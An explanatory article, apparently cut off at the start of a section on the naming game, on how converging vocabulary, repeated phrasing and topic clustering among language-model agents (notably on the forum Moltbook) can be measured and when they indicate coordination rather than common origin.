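# Converging vocabulary, repetition and topic clustering as signs of coordination among language-model agents

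## The three signals and what counts as coordination

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, to decide what to write or do next, and that runs in a loop so it can continue without a person typing each request. Companies and hobbyists run these agents in groups, where the agents pass work to one another, argue, or post on shared forums. Sometimes the agents in a group start to use fewer different words, repeat the same phrases, and keep to a few subjects. Among people, these are familiar signs of a team or community that has developed its own way of speaking. Whether they are also signs of coordination among agents depends on how agents produce text and on what one means by coordination.

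### How an agent's text comes about

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. The software around the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training on an enormous body of writing sets the model's weights, the numbers that define the function. After training, the weights normally stay the same, even when an agent reads thousands of messages from other agents.

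The context window does change from one moment to the next. It is the limited stretch of text that the model takes in when it produces its next token. It usually starts with a system prompt, which gives standing instructions from the agent's operator, such as "You are a cautious accountant; answer briefly." The rest consists of the messages, documents and stored notes that the software has loaded, and the agent's own output so far. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a post on the agent forum Moltbook as the pretrained model's output when given the agent's system prompt and the current thread.

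In ordinary operation, one agent's writing can affect another's only if it reaches the other's context window, either directly or through someone's notes. If one agent writes "brittle" and a second agent's software loads the message, the second agent usually becomes more likely to write "brittle" too, because in the text that models learn from, a word that has appeared once in a conversation tends to appear again. The second agent doesn't need to have a goal for this to happen. Two agents that have never exchanged a message may also write alike because both run on the same company's model.

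### Three signals in one small log

Suppose three agents look after a greenhouse and leave messages in a shared log. On Monday, one writes that the humidity readings "wobble", another mentions "jitter", and the third reports a sensor that "wanders". By Friday, their vocabulary has narrowed, and all three write "drift" instead.

One phrasing began to recur during the week. On Tuesday one agent ended a message with "Noting this for the next pass," and by Friday every message ended that way, including one that only said there was nothing to note. The topic also became stable. The week's first messages were about heating, aphids and a late delivery of compost, but the last eleven were all about calibrating sensors, even though the aphids were still there.

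Researchers score vocabulary from counts of distinct words, repetition from counts of repeated word sequences, and topic clustering from numerical representations of meaning. One score can change without the others. For example, agents may discuss calibration for a month while constantly varying their wording, or the same closing phrase may spread across messages on every subject.

### Convergence, coordination and convention

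Convergence means that different agents' writing becomes more similar over time, whatever the cause. Agents that wrote alike from the start have not converged, and neither has a single agent that repeats itself.

Agents coordinate when their choices depend on one another's because matching, or fitting together, serves an aim. Choices can fit together without matching. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis gives the example of campers looking for firewood, who each do best by walking in a direction nobody else has taken. Similarly, agents that divide a job well may write less and less alike, one about tests and another about documentation. Coordination therefore need not produce converging language, and the absence of convergence does not show that agents are working against each other.

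A convention is a special outcome of coordination, and Lewis's account of it remains the usual starting point. In one of his examples, the telephone exchange in his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut off local calls without warning after three minutes. Both people wanted to resume the call, so one had to ring back while the other waited. Residents came to follow the rule that the original caller rings back. Lewis points out that other rules would have worked almost as well, such as having the person called ring back, or the older of the two. Residents kept to their rule because they expected the other person to keep to it.

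David Lewis's first, rough definition of a convention has three conditions. In some recurring situation, everyone in a population conforms to a regularity, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone prefers to conform if the others do, because the situation is a coordination problem that general conformity solves. His fuller definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes, adds among other things that there must be another, incompatible regularity that everyone would want everyone to follow if nearly everyone already did. It also requires all this to be common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

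The two conditions that matter most for language among agents are the alternative and the mutual expectation. Under the alternative condition, agents that all write "Python" for the programming language have not settled anything among themselves, because the convention belongs to the human programmers whose text the models learned from. The expectation condition excludes parallel habits. Lewis writes that someone who conforms to a language without a reason, as a small child may, is not party to the convention. In his later account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out as six conditions, the belief that others conform must give each member a reason to conform.

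Taken literally, Lewis's conditions require psychological states, such as expectations, that a language model may not have. Critics have found them too demanding even for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Tyler Burge, who imagines an isolated society whose members believe, on religious grounds, that theirs is the only possible language. Burge argues that they still speak it by convention, because with a different history they could have had another language that served about as well and took about as much effort to learn. Robert Sugden analyses conventions as strategies that, once established, resist invasion by deviants. Both proposals depend less on what members think and more on facts about their situation, which makes them easier to apply to agents. An observer can ask whether an agent would have chosen differently had the others done so, and whether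 it gains anything by matching them, without deciding whether it has beliefs.

Arbitrariness may also come in degrees. Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman, and later Cailin O'Connor, tie it to how likely a solution was to emerge. This matters a great deal for copies of one model. If a model picks "drift" in 95 of 100 fresh starts, then three copies that agree on "drift" have made a choice that was hardly arbitrary.

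Even so, agents can use a shared default to coordinate. Lewis discusses experiments by the economist Thomas Schelling in which people had to make matching choices without communicating. They often did much better than chance by picking whichever option stood out. Copies of one model are an extreme case, since whatever stands out to one copy is likely to stand out to the rest. Two copies told to match may therefore succeed on the first attempt without communicating, and they are coordinating if each picks the obvious option because it expects the other to. Copies that were not told to match may produce the same words, but this is resemblance rather than coordination.

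### Other ways to arrive at similar language

Several other processes make agents' language similar, and each can do so without any coordination among the agents.

- Common source: the agents share a model, training data or instructions. Two agents that have never met both call every plan "robust".
- Shared topic: the subject dictates the words. Ten agents discussing a flood all write "river", "levee" and "evacuate".
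- Self-repetition: an agent's own earlier text returns to its context window and shapes what follows. An agent that once signed off with "Onward!" signs off that way forty times, whether or not anybody answers.
- Sorting: similar agents join a community or stay in it, and no agent changes. A poetry forum grows more lyrical because the plain writers stop posting.
- Adaptation without a joint aim: an agent takes up a word from a thread it has read, although nothing hangs on whether the two match.
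- Central direction: one operator runs thirty accounts and instructs all of them to praise the same cryptocurrency.

Adaptation is the hardest of these to tell from coordination, because in both cases the agents influence one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) defines a related idea, socialization, as change in an agent's behaviour that sustained interaction causes, beyond the drift the agent would have shown anyway and any change that comes from outside. An agent that meets this definition has adapted, but the definition leaves open whether it did so in order to match other agents. Human fashion raises the same difficulty. The philosopher Wayne Davis, whom the encyclopedia also cites, holds that fashion conventions solve no coordination problem, since people do not usually care how others dress.

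### Ten agents and one new word

Imagine ten agents that maintain a piece of software together. On Monday none of them has a name for a change to an outdated copy of a file, but by Friday all ten call it a "ghost edit".

Perhaps the agents hand such changes to one another by label, and an agent that receives an unfamiliar label has to stop and ask. After a few delays, each keeps to "ghost edit" because the others use it, though "stale patch" would have worked just as well. That would be a convention, or as close to one as agents come. But the ten agents may instead be copies of one model that produces "ghost edit" whenever it meets the fault, which first appeared on Wednesday. In that case, each would have come up with the term independently. The operator may also have added the term to all ten system prompts on Tuesday night. Or one agent may have coined it, and the other nine may have picked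 it up from the message in their context windows, without the term improving their performance on any task.

These histories can also occur together. Self-repetition cannot explain how the term reached ten agents, but it explains fairly well why each agent kept using it. Sorting requires the group's membership to change, so a reader can rule it out if the log shows the same ten accounts all week. If the log has no names, the reader can't be sure the membership stayed the same.

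The histories differ in what each agent would have written if the others had written something else. A log contains only what the agents did write, so to learn more, an investigator has to look outside it, for instance by reading the system prompts, rerunning the group from the start, or changing what one agent reads.

### Moltbook

Researchers can make that kind of intervention in laboratory groups, but mostly cannot on Moltbook, the source of the largest public record of agents writing to one another. Matt Schlicht launched this forum for agents on 28 January 2026. People can read it but are not supposed to take part, as TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'* explains. It works much like Reddit, with agents writing posts, commenting on them and voting them up or down in topical forums called submolts. Moltbook grew up around OpenClaw,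 open-source software for running an agent.

*Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an investigation by the Brazilian business magazine Exame, describes how agents join Moltbook and post there. A person tells an agent to read a file of instructions. The agent registers and receives an access key and a link. Its owner can use the link to claim the account by confirming an e-mail address and posting a code on X. To publish, the agent's software sends Moltbook a title, a text and the name of a submolt. The model that writes the text can run on the operator's own computer or server. Moltbook may first set a test meant to admit software and keep people out. Moltbook's documentation recommends that agents return every 30 minutes to check notifications, answer comments, read the feed and vote.

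An account can therefore stay active without a human command for each message, while its operator still sets its aims and subjects. Li, Li and Zhou write that there are no human users in the interaction loop. That seems too strong given Exame's description. CNBC also reported, according to TechRadar, that humans appeared to have explicitly directed the posts. In the forum's first days, an exposed database let outsiders post as any agent, so account names in the earliest data are weak evidence of who wrote what. How much the agents remember between sessions is also disputed.

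Meta confirmed on 10 March 2026 that it had bought the forum Moltbook. On 1 October, Moltbook displayed 2.92 million registered agents, of which 214,000 had a verified link to a human owner. Neither figure counts active agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia, with Giordano De Marzo and Andres Marin, 2026) reports about 185,000 active agents behind more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. The archive that Li, Han and colleagues used runs from 27 January to 6 May and holds about 179,000 agents and 3.1 million posts, but only 1.7 million comments. Agents answer one another in comments, so results about mutual influence may depend on which collection a researcher used.

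Moltbook listed more than 33,000 submolts by October, yet 80% of the recent posts that Exame sampled were in one called "general". Posts in Exame's sample of 24,538 also seem to have settled on a topic. Between the forum's viral phase and June to September, the share of posts about engineering agents rose from 15.7% to 27.6%, and the share with terms about consciousness and existence fell from 5.4% to 1.1%. Over the same interval, the share of sampled posts written by the ten busiest accounts rose from 6% to 52%, so a few operators' choices of subject could account for much of the shift.

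## How vocabulary, repetition and topic clustering are measured

Scores for vocabulary, repetition and topic clustering depend on how the agents write, but also on the amount of text, the number of agents and the software's settings. Several of the best-known scores move steadily in one direction as a collection grows, even if every agent keeps writing as before, so a forum that only gets busier can look as if its members are converging.

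### Vocabulary

The simplest measure of lexical diversity is the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text (types) divided by the total number of words (tokens). Tokens here are whole words, not the pieces that a language model produces. "The sensor drifts and the sensor drifts" has seven words, four of them different, so its ratio is 4/7, or about 0.57.

The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because a writer keeps reusing "the" and "sensor" while new words become scarcer. Heaps' law describes how vocabulary grows:

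V = K n^b

Here V is the number of different words, n is the length of the text in words, and K and b are constants that vary with the writer and the language, with b between 0 and 1. Rosillo-Rodes, San Miguel and Sánchez (2024), in *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora*, fitted the law to six collections of more than a billion words each, made up of books, web pages and tweets in English, Spanish and Turkish. They found values of b from 0.53 to 0.61. Dividing both sides of the equation by n gives the type-token ratio, V/n = K n^(b−1). Since b is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the ratio falls as the text gets longer.

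The size of the effect is easy to underestimate. Take a writer with K = 4 and b = 0.6. In 100 words this writer uses about 63 different ones, a ratio of 0.63. In 10,000 words the same writer uses about 1,005 different ones, a ratio of 0.10. Every doubling of the text takes roughly 24% off the ratio. Anyone who compared a quiet Monday's log with a busy Friday's would report a collapse in vocabulary, although nothing about the writing had changed. (The formula is only a rough guide for very short texts. With these constants it predicts more different words than there are words in any text shorter than 32.)

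Linguists have tried for a century to remove this dependence. One approach is to transform the counts, for example by dividing the logarithm of V by the logarithm of n. For the imaginary writer above, that index still falls from 0.90 to 0.75 as the text grows from 100 to 10,000 words. In *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts*, Bestgen compared ten indices on essays by learners of English, and the transformations did badly. The indices that did well all cut every text to the same length in some way.

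*MATTR User Manual* (Covington, 2007) describes the moving-average type-token ratio, which is calculated by finding the type-token ratio in a window of fixed size, often 50 words, moving the window through the text one word at a time, and averaging the results. Another index, HD-D, gives the type-token ratio expected in a random sample of, say, 42 words from anywhere in the text. It can be calculated exactly from the word counts, without drawing samples.

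MTLD, the measure of textual lexical diversity, fixes the type-token ratio and lets the length vary. A program reads the text from the start and updates the ratio after each word. When the ratio falls to 0.72, the program counts one "factor", resets the ratio and starts again with the next word. Any words left over at the end count as a fraction of a factor, in proportion to how far their ratio has fallen from 1 towards 0.72. The score is the number of words divided by the number of factors. Suppose a text of 340 words yields four full factors and a remainder with a ratio of 0.86, which is halfway to the threshold. The text then has 4.5 factors and a score of 75.6. The program also reads the text backwards. If it finds four factors in that direction, the second score is 85, and MTLD is the average of the two, about 80. This means the text runs for about 80 words, on average, before repetition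 lowers the ratio to 0.72.

MTLD is unreliable for short texts. *PSI-Bench* (2026), which applies it to dialogue from models that simulate patients with depression, leaves out conversations with fewer than 100 words from the patient. *Reviews Matter* (2018) sets the same minimum for 28 million chapters of fan fiction. Many comments on an agent forum are shorter than that. A researcher can join an agent's comments together to reach the minimum, but the score then also reflects repetition from one comment to the next.

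Even the indices that account for text length have a setting that someone must choose, and Bestgen shows that the choice matters. HD-D gave almost identical results for longer and shorter samples of the same essay, but changing the sample size used in its calculation changed which essays scored as more diverse than others. The moving average similarly depends on the size of its window. If an agent ends every 120-word message with the same sentence, the repetition does not lower its score with a 50-word window, because no window contains the sentence twice, but it does with a 200-word window. It makes sense to report results for several settings and to distrust a trend that appears under only one of them.

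The type-token ratio also ignores how evenly a writer uses the words. Shannon entropy takes this into account. If p is the share of the text that a given word makes up, entropy is

H = −Σ p log p

summed over all the different words. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and with natural logarithms it is the nat. Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language of two words, g and m. Three texts of ten words each contain both, so all three have a ratio of 0.2. If g makes up half the text, the entropy is 0.69 nats. If g appears twice it is 0.50, and if g appears once it is 0.33. For agents, this is the case where everyone still uses "wobble" now and then but "drift" has taken over.

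Entropy also depends on text length. It rose with sample size in all six collections, and in large texts it could be calculated from the type-token ratio. A paper that reports a change in both may therefore be reporting the same change twice. To avoid relying on one number, *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) treats lexical diversity as several dimensions, including text length, the number of different words and how evenly they are used.

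Running totals of vocabulary can also mislead. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) measures vocabulary in long conversations between models by counting all the different words used since the start. This total can never fall, and it would keep growing even if a group of agents used only twenty words a day, as long as one of them was new. Growth that is slower or faster than a suitable reference can be informative, and the paper plots such a reference.

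All the measures so far describe one body of text. To ask whether two agents, or two communities, use the same words, researchers often turn to the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It compares two lists of word shares, P and Q, with their average, M:

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ [H(P) + H(Q)]

Suppose one agent's log is half "wobble" and half "sensor", and another's is half "sensor" and half "drift". The shares of "wobble", "sensor" and "drift" are P = (0.5, 0.5, 0) for the first log and Q = (0, 0.5, 0.5) for the second, and their average is M = (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). P and Q each have an entropy of 1 bit, and M has an entropy of 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. The divergence is the entropy of M minus the average entropy of P and Q, or 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 bits. As *Generalized Word Shift Graphs* (2020) explains, with base-2 logarithms the divergence runs from 0 for texts with identical word shares to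 1 for texts with no words in common, so these two agents are halfway along the scale.

Small samples inflate the divergence. Two samples from the same source will differ by chance, mostly in their rare words, and the formula counts this as a real difference. *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails* (2015) simulates this case and finds that the error scales as the number of different words in the sample divided by the sample's length, which is the type-token ratio. For the writer above, the error would therefore be about six times as large at 100 words as at 10,000. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) derives a bias of the same kind, with vocabulary size divided by sample size. Two forums with shrinking traffic will therefore appear to grow apart in vocabulary. A simple check is to split one forum's posts at random into two samples of the size in question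 and compute the divergence between them. The result is the divergence to expect from chance alone.

Even with large samples, the divergence is insensitive to newly coined terms. *Generalized Entropies and the Similarity of Texts* (Altmann, Dias and Gerlach, 2016) shows that words in a particular range of frequencies dominate the divergence, and a new term usually lies outside that range. Suppose one group uses "ghost edit" once in every 10,000 words and the other never does. Counted as a single word, the term adds 0.00005 bits. If "the" makes up 5% of one group's words and 4% of the other's, it adds about 0.0004 bits, eight times as much. A community could develop a dozen terms of its own, a clear sign of a shared vocabulary, and its divergence from its neighbours would barely change. Finding such terms requires looking at individual words. Li, Han and colleagues partly address the problem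 by leaving out very common function words and keeping the 10,000 most frequent of the rest, which removes "the" but may also remove the rarest coinages.

### Repetition

Exact duplicates are the easiest kind of repetition to find. A program puts every post into lower case, strips the punctuation and counts the posts whose text matches another's. This method misses posts that differ by even one word. To catch near duplicates, researchers commonly cut each text into overlapping sequences of words, called n-grams, and divide the number of n-grams that two texts share by the number that occur in either. "Noting this for the next pass" and "Noting this for the next shift" each contain four three-word sequences. They share three of the five distinct sequences, so their similarity is 0.6. Researchers then have to decide how high the similarity must be for two texts to count as near duplicates.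 A threshold that works for long posts will work badly for one-line comments, where a single word can change half of the n-grams.

Repetition often consists of a phrase shared by texts that otherwise differ. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) measures repetition within a single text as 1 minus the ratio of distinct n-grams to all n-grams. For repetition across texts, *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) describes a score that takes every four-word sequence in a text, counts the other texts in which it occurs, adds up these counts, adds 1 and takes the logarithm. The final score is the average over all texts. Suppose a log has 20 messages that have nothing in common except that each ends with "Noting this for the next pass". The phrase contains three four-word sequences, and each occurs in 19 other messages. The counts add up to 57, so every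 message scores ln 58, or about 4.06.

Researchers call this the self-repetition score, a confusing name here because the score doesn't require any agent to repeat itself. It is the same whether one agent ended 20 messages with the phrase or 20 agents did so once each. That difference is crucial for judging coordination, because only the second case involves similarity between agents. Counting how many different agents used each phrase separates the two cases. The count should exclude quotations and any signature that an agent's software adds automatically.

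Birth and death rates measure the daily turnover of phrases. Li, Li and Zhou treat an n-gram as active from the first day it appears in their collection to the last, even on days in between when nobody used it. The birth rate is the share of today's active n-grams that appear for the first time today. The death rate is the share of yesterday's active n-grams that appeared for the last time yesterday. If 180 n-grams are active on Monday, 10 of them never appear again, and 30 new ones appear on Tuesday, then 200 are active on Tuesday. The birth rate is 30/200, or 15%, and the death rate is 10/180, or 5.6%.

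Li, Li and Zhou found that neither the birth rate nor the death rate of n-grams approached zero on Moltbook, and they took this as evidence of turnover rather than convergence. Heaps' law makes that inference doubtful. With K = 4 and b = 0.6, a writer who has already produced 10,000 words still adds about six new words in the next hundred, and about one in the next hundred after a million words. New phrases run out even more slowly than new words, so a community whose members had all agreed on their technical terms would still produce new n-grams as long as they kept writing. A birth rate therefore needs a comparison, such as the rate in human writing of the same volume. Both rates are also distorted near the ends of the data, because every phrase counts as new on the first day, and a phrase that people use once a month will seem to have died if its next use falls after the last day.

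File compression gives a quick measure of many kinds of repetition at once. Programs such as gzip replace a repeated string with a short reference to an earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more. The compression ratio is usually the original size divided by the compressed size, so a higher value means more repetition. Some researchers use the inverse, which turns a ratio of 2.5 into 0.4, and a lower value then means more repetition. *SPA* (2026), which compares methods for rewriting articles as training data, uses this inverse ratio. The order of the texts also affects the result, because gzip only finds repeats within about the previous 32,000 characters.

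*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* also shows that differences in length can distort measures of repetition. It compares news articles with summaries of them by six language models, using compression ratio, which is higher for more repetitive text. The articles averaged 452 words and had a ratio of 2.62, while GPT-4's summaries averaged 55 words and had a ratio of 2.36. The first three sentences of the same articles averaged 76 words and had a ratio of 2.37, almost the same as GPT-4's summaries. Human-written summaries averaged 52 words and had a ratio of 2.28, so GPT-4's text was more repetitive than human writing of similar length. When the researchers cut all the summaries to the same length, the models' writing again measured as less diverse than the human writing.

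Compression can also detect repeated grammar. One method replaces each word with its part of speech and then compresses the sequence of labels. For example, "The sensor drifts again" and "The heater fails often" both become article, noun, verb, adverb. In the comparison of news summaries, this method identified more differences between human and model text than any other score.

Self-BLEU is based on BLEU, a machine translation score. BLEU measures how many of the n-grams in one text, typically one to four words long, also occur in a reference text, and it penalises texts that are too short. Self-BLEU scores each text in a collection against all the others and averages the results. A higher value means that the texts overlap more. In the study of news summaries, self-BLEU had the advantage of correlating little with length. However, its computing time grows with the square of the number of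 texts, so 10,000 posts require comparing about 50 million pairs. The study recommends reporting self-BLEU together with compression ratios and the self-repetition score, and always stating the length of the texts.

All these scores compare strings of characters or words, so they miss paraphrase. "Sensor four is drifting again" and "The fourth probe has wandered off its baseline once more" report the same fault but share no words. This is a serious gap for language models, which can reword an idea almost without limit. A hundred agents could send the same message in different words and get an excellent score for diversity. Overlap can also be high when agents are not converging. Agents that quote a message to disagree with it share long n-grams with it, and agents that have to copy the same error code share them with each other.

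### Meaning and topics

TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency) brings a comparison of texts closer to their meaning by giving more weight to the words that set each text apart. It multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a text by the logarithm of a ratio, the total number of texts over the number that contain the word. In a collection of 1,000 posts, a word found in only 10 gets a weight of ln 100, or about 4.6, each time it appears, while a word found in all of them gets ln 1, or 0. Each post becomes a list of weights, one for each word in the collection, and the cosine between two lists measures how far the posts share distinctive words.

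TF-IDF gives a word less weight as more posts use it. If "drift" spreads from 10 posts in 1,000 to 500, its weight falls from 4.6 to 0.69. A researcher who recalculates the weights each week will therefore give less weight to a word because the agents are taking it up. The weights should come from a fixed reference collection. Even then, TF-IDF doesn't recognize synonyms, so it treats "sensor" and "probe" as no more related than "sensor" and "compost".

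Embeddings handle synonyms much better. A separate neural network, trained to place texts of similar meaning close together, converts each post into a vector of several hundred numbers. The usual summary is the mean pairwise cosine, which is the average of the cosines between all pairs of posts. Li, Han and colleagues calculate it for each submolt and each week, using a random sample of 1,000 posts where there are more, and then fit a straight line to see whether it rises. They compute the same trend for posts drawn from across all the submolts they study. This second trend matters because a new model or a change in the default instructions could make posts more alike everywhere, so a rise in one submolt might not reflect anything particular to it.

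Cosines from different embedding models are not directly comparable. Li, Han and colleagues use a small open model with 384 numbers per vector, and Kong and colleagues use a larger one from OpenAI, so a cosine of 0.3 may indicate a different degree of similarity in each study. Embeddings also tend to reflect a text's subject more than its position on that subject. "The sensor is drifting" and "the sensor is not drifting" usually have similar embeddings, and two agents arguing about calibration can have a high cosine. Measures based on meaning are not always better than word counts. In the study of news summaries, a score that used embeddings hardly varied between human and model texts, ranging from 0.67 to 0.70.

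An average over pairs also hides whether the posts form clusters. If a forum's 100 posts consist of five unrelated messages posted 20 times each, and posts of different messages have a cosine of 0, the mean pairwise cosine is 0.19. A forum of 100 posts in which every pair has a cosine of 0.2 has nearly the same mean, even though it contains no duplicates.

The Vendi Score separates these two cases. Its calculation takes a table of the cosines between every pair of texts, divides it by the number of texts, and finds the eigenvalues of the result, which add up to 1 and describe how many independent directions the texts spread over. The score is the exponential of the entropy of these eigenvalues and can be read as an effective number of different texts. Two identical texts score 1, two unrelated texts score 2, and two texts with a cosine of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and score 1.75.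 The five groups of copied posts score 5, and the 100 posts with a cosine of 0.2 for every pair score about 63. Because more texts usually mean a higher score, Kong and colleagues divide it by the number of texts, and in one analysis they also compare blocks of text of equal length.

Another way to find tight groups is to look at each post's nearest neighbours. Li, Li and Zhou take the ten posts from the same day that are most similar to a given post and average their cosine similarities to it. This average would be 1 in the forum of copied messages and 0.2 in the other. The ten nearest posts are likely to be closer on days with more posts, because there are more to choose from, so a comparison between days should use the same number of posts from each.

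Kong and colleagues also measure how conversations change over many rounds. They embed the text of every ten rounds as one block and define the distance between two blocks as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The distance from the first block shows how far a conversation has moved from its starting point, and the distance between neighbouring blocks shows how fast it is changing. Both are necessary because a conversation can keep changing while staying at the same distance from where it began. They also compare separate runs at the same stage. If runs that never communicated with each other arrive at similar subjects, a common source is the likely explanation. This makes the comparison across runs more useful for finding causes than any measure computed from a single log. But most of their experiments have three runs per condition, which gives only three pairs to average,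 so the estimate is rough.

Researchers identify shared subjects with topic models or clustering. A topic model treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities, and searches for the topics that best account for the words in the collection. Clustering puts each post in the group whose centre is nearest to the post's embedding. In the most common versions of both, the researcher chooses the number of topics in advance. That number affects the share of posts in the largest topic, so the share alone doesn't show whether a forum is concentrated on a few subjects. For example, the largest topic may hold 60% of a forum's posts when they are divided into five topics, but 10% when they are divided into fifty.

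Most of these methods also begin from random starting values, which are determined by a number called the seed. Consider four posts: a calm one and an alarmed one about heating, and a calm one and an alarmed one about aphids. An algorithm that has to form two groups may split them by subject from one start and by tone from another. In either grouping, no post is closer to the centre of the other group, so the algorithm stops at whichever grouping it reaches first. The same thing happens with thousands of posts, where it is harder to notice. Anyone who claims that a topic has taken over should repeat the analysis with other seeds and other numbers of topics. They should also fit the topics once, to the posts from all weeks together, and then follow each topic's share. If they fit new topics every week, a change in the shares may come from the fitting.

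### Why a stable average does not show agreement

Researchers often summarise a day's discussion by its centroid, the average of all its post vectors. A short calculation shows that the centroids of two days can point in almost the same direction, with a cosine near 1, even if the agents have not settled on anything.

Suppose each post is a vector v = m + e of length 1, where m is the same for all posts and e is the post's own deviation. The deviations are independent of one another and average out to zero. If the squared length of m is 0.2, the deviations must have an average squared length of 0.8, since each post has a squared length of 1, so most of what is in a post is particular to that post.

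For two different posts, the cosine is (m + e₁) · (m + e₂). The terms that contain a deviation average to zero because the deviations are independent, leaving only m · m. The average cosine is therefore 0.2, whether the posts come from the same day or different days.

Averaging n posts from one day to get their centroid leaves the common part m unchanged, but the deviations largely cancel, and what remains of them has an average squared length of only 0.8/n. For 10,000 posts that is 0.00008, so the centroid's squared length is about 0.20008. The dot product of two days' centroids is still 0.2 on average. Dividing it by the product of their lengths gives a cosine of 0.2/0.20008, or about 0.9996.

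| Posts per day | Cosine between two days' centroids | Average cosine between two posts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 100 | about 0.96 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | about 0.996 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | about 0.9996 | 0.20 |

The last row has more posts than the first, but the posts themselves are no different. On a new forum, where traffic rises quickly, the cosine between daily centroids will therefore climb towards 1 in the first days even if no agent ever reads another's post. This happens even when the posts have little in common. If the average cosine between posts were only 0.02, two days of 10,000 posts each would still have centroids with a cosine of 0.995.

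Li, Li and Zhou also point out that a stable average does not imply similar posts, so they report the cosine between all pairs of posts from different days alongside the cosine between centroids. If each post's vector has length 1, the average cosine over all pairs from two days equals the dot product of the two centroids. The cosine between centroids divides this dot product by the centroids' lengths, which removes information about how similar the posts within each day are. Because of this relationship, the average over pairs can be calculated from the centroids alone, without comparing individual posts, even when there are millions of them.

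A steady centroid indicates that the overall mix of subjects has not shifted much, but individual agents may still have changed subjects. If half the agents write about aphids and half about calibration, and they all swap the next week, the centroid stays the same.

### What a fair comparison with people has to match

A raw score for a group of agents, such as a mean pairwise cosine of 0.2, is hard to interpret on its own. The natural comparison is with a human community, but it helps only if the two collections of text are alike in everything except who wrote them.

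For the reasons above, the first step is to control for length, both of each text and of the collection as a whole. Researchers usually do this by cutting texts. *SPA* drops texts with fewer than 100 words and keeps the first 100 words of the rest. This is simple, but it compares only openings, which may well be more uniform than the rest of the agents' posts. Taking 100 consecutive words from a random position in each text avoids this problem. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* points out that cutting is also inconvenient for later research, because when a new collection has shorter texts, researchers have to cut the old ones again and recalculate.

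The conversations being compared also have to match in subject, because people or agents discussing software will share more words than people discussing their weekends. For their human baseline, Kong and colleagues matched open discussion threads from Reddit to the models' conversations by topic and total length. The matched conversations may still differ in ways that affect the comparison, since one thread can be a request for help and another with the same topic label can be a quarrel.

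Many comparisons don't account for the number of authors. In a hypothetical forum, posts by different accounts have an average cosine similarity of 0.2, and posts by the same account average 0.7. If there are thousands of accounts and each writes very little, the mean over all pairs is about 0.2. If one account comes to write half of all posts, a quarter of all pairs consist of two posts by that account, and the mean rises to about 0.33 even though no agent has changed its language. This matters on Moltbook, where a few accounts produce a large share of the posts. It is safest to compare only posts by different authors, cap the number of posts per author and apply the same rules to the human forum. Even these steps will not fully separate the authors if one operator runs several accounts.

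Communities change as they age, so a new agent forum should be compared with a human forum in its first weeks. A forum at that stage is full of introductions and questions about how the place works, and nearly every phrase is new to it by definition. In a human forum that has run for fifteen years, members have had time to develop jargon and the dissatisfied ones have left.

The language of a text affects how large its vocabulary appears. In the data that Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues collected, 1.8 billion words of English tweets contained 2.8 million different words, while the same number of words in Turkish tweets contained 13.3 million. Turkish builds words by adding endings, so one root appears in many forms. If the share of Turkish posts on a forum fell, the forum's vocabulary would appear to narrow. Within a single language, entropy was higher in informal writing such as tweets than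 in books or on websites. Agents that write in a polished style may therefore have lower entropy than people who write in slang and abbreviations, even if the agents are no more alike in what they write about.

The time window should be the same length for both groups and, if possible, cover the same dates, since a big news story pushes everyone towards the same words for a week. But recent posts on a human forum may have been written or polished by language models, which would make the human baseline resemble the agents. Posts from before 2022 largely avoid this problem but concern different events. An agent forum that opened in January 2026 can also match a human forum in both age and dates only if the two opened at about the same time. Researchers usually have to choose between matching age and matching dates, and can then repeat the comparison with the other matched to see whether the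 result holds.

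## The naming game: how a population can settle on one word

A rising similarity score can show that agents' language has converged, but not how. The naming game is a precise theory of one possible mechanism. Agents meet in pairs and try to use the same name for a thing. Under very simple rules, the whole population settles on one word, although nobody chose it for the group. The theory also predicts what an outside observer would see, so the observer can compare a log with those predictions.

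### Agents that named one another

The computer scientist Luc Steels described an early version of the game in *A Self-Organizing Spatial Vocabulary* (1995). He simulated agents on a grid that had to identify one another. In a typical conversation, the speaker pointed at a third agent, then either named it or described its position with words for relations such as "front" and "left". The listener replied with the name or description it used for the agent it thought the speaker meant, and the speaker confirmed or rejected the answer. The agents started with no words, and an agent that lacked a word for something had a 5% chance of making one up. Each agent tracked how often each word succeeded over five conversations at a time, and was likely to change a word that succeeded in fewer than about half of them.

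In an example with five agents, the group had four different names for one of its members after 200 conversations. After 500, all five agreed on the name "TI" for another member, and after 1,000 they shared nearly the whole vocabulary, though agreement on the last meaning took about 3,000. Steels then added a sixth agent that knew no words. Within 300 conversations it had learned most of the vocabulary but still used its own word for one of the other agents.

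### The rules of the minimal game

These agents had to learn names and spatial terms together, which makes the process hard to analyse. Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues (2006), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, reduced the game to a form that physicists could study with the methods they use for large numbers of particles. All agents name the same single object. Each has an inventory, a list of words for that object, which starts empty and can grow without limit. At every step the simulation picks two agents at random and makes one the speaker and the other the hearer. They then follow these rules:

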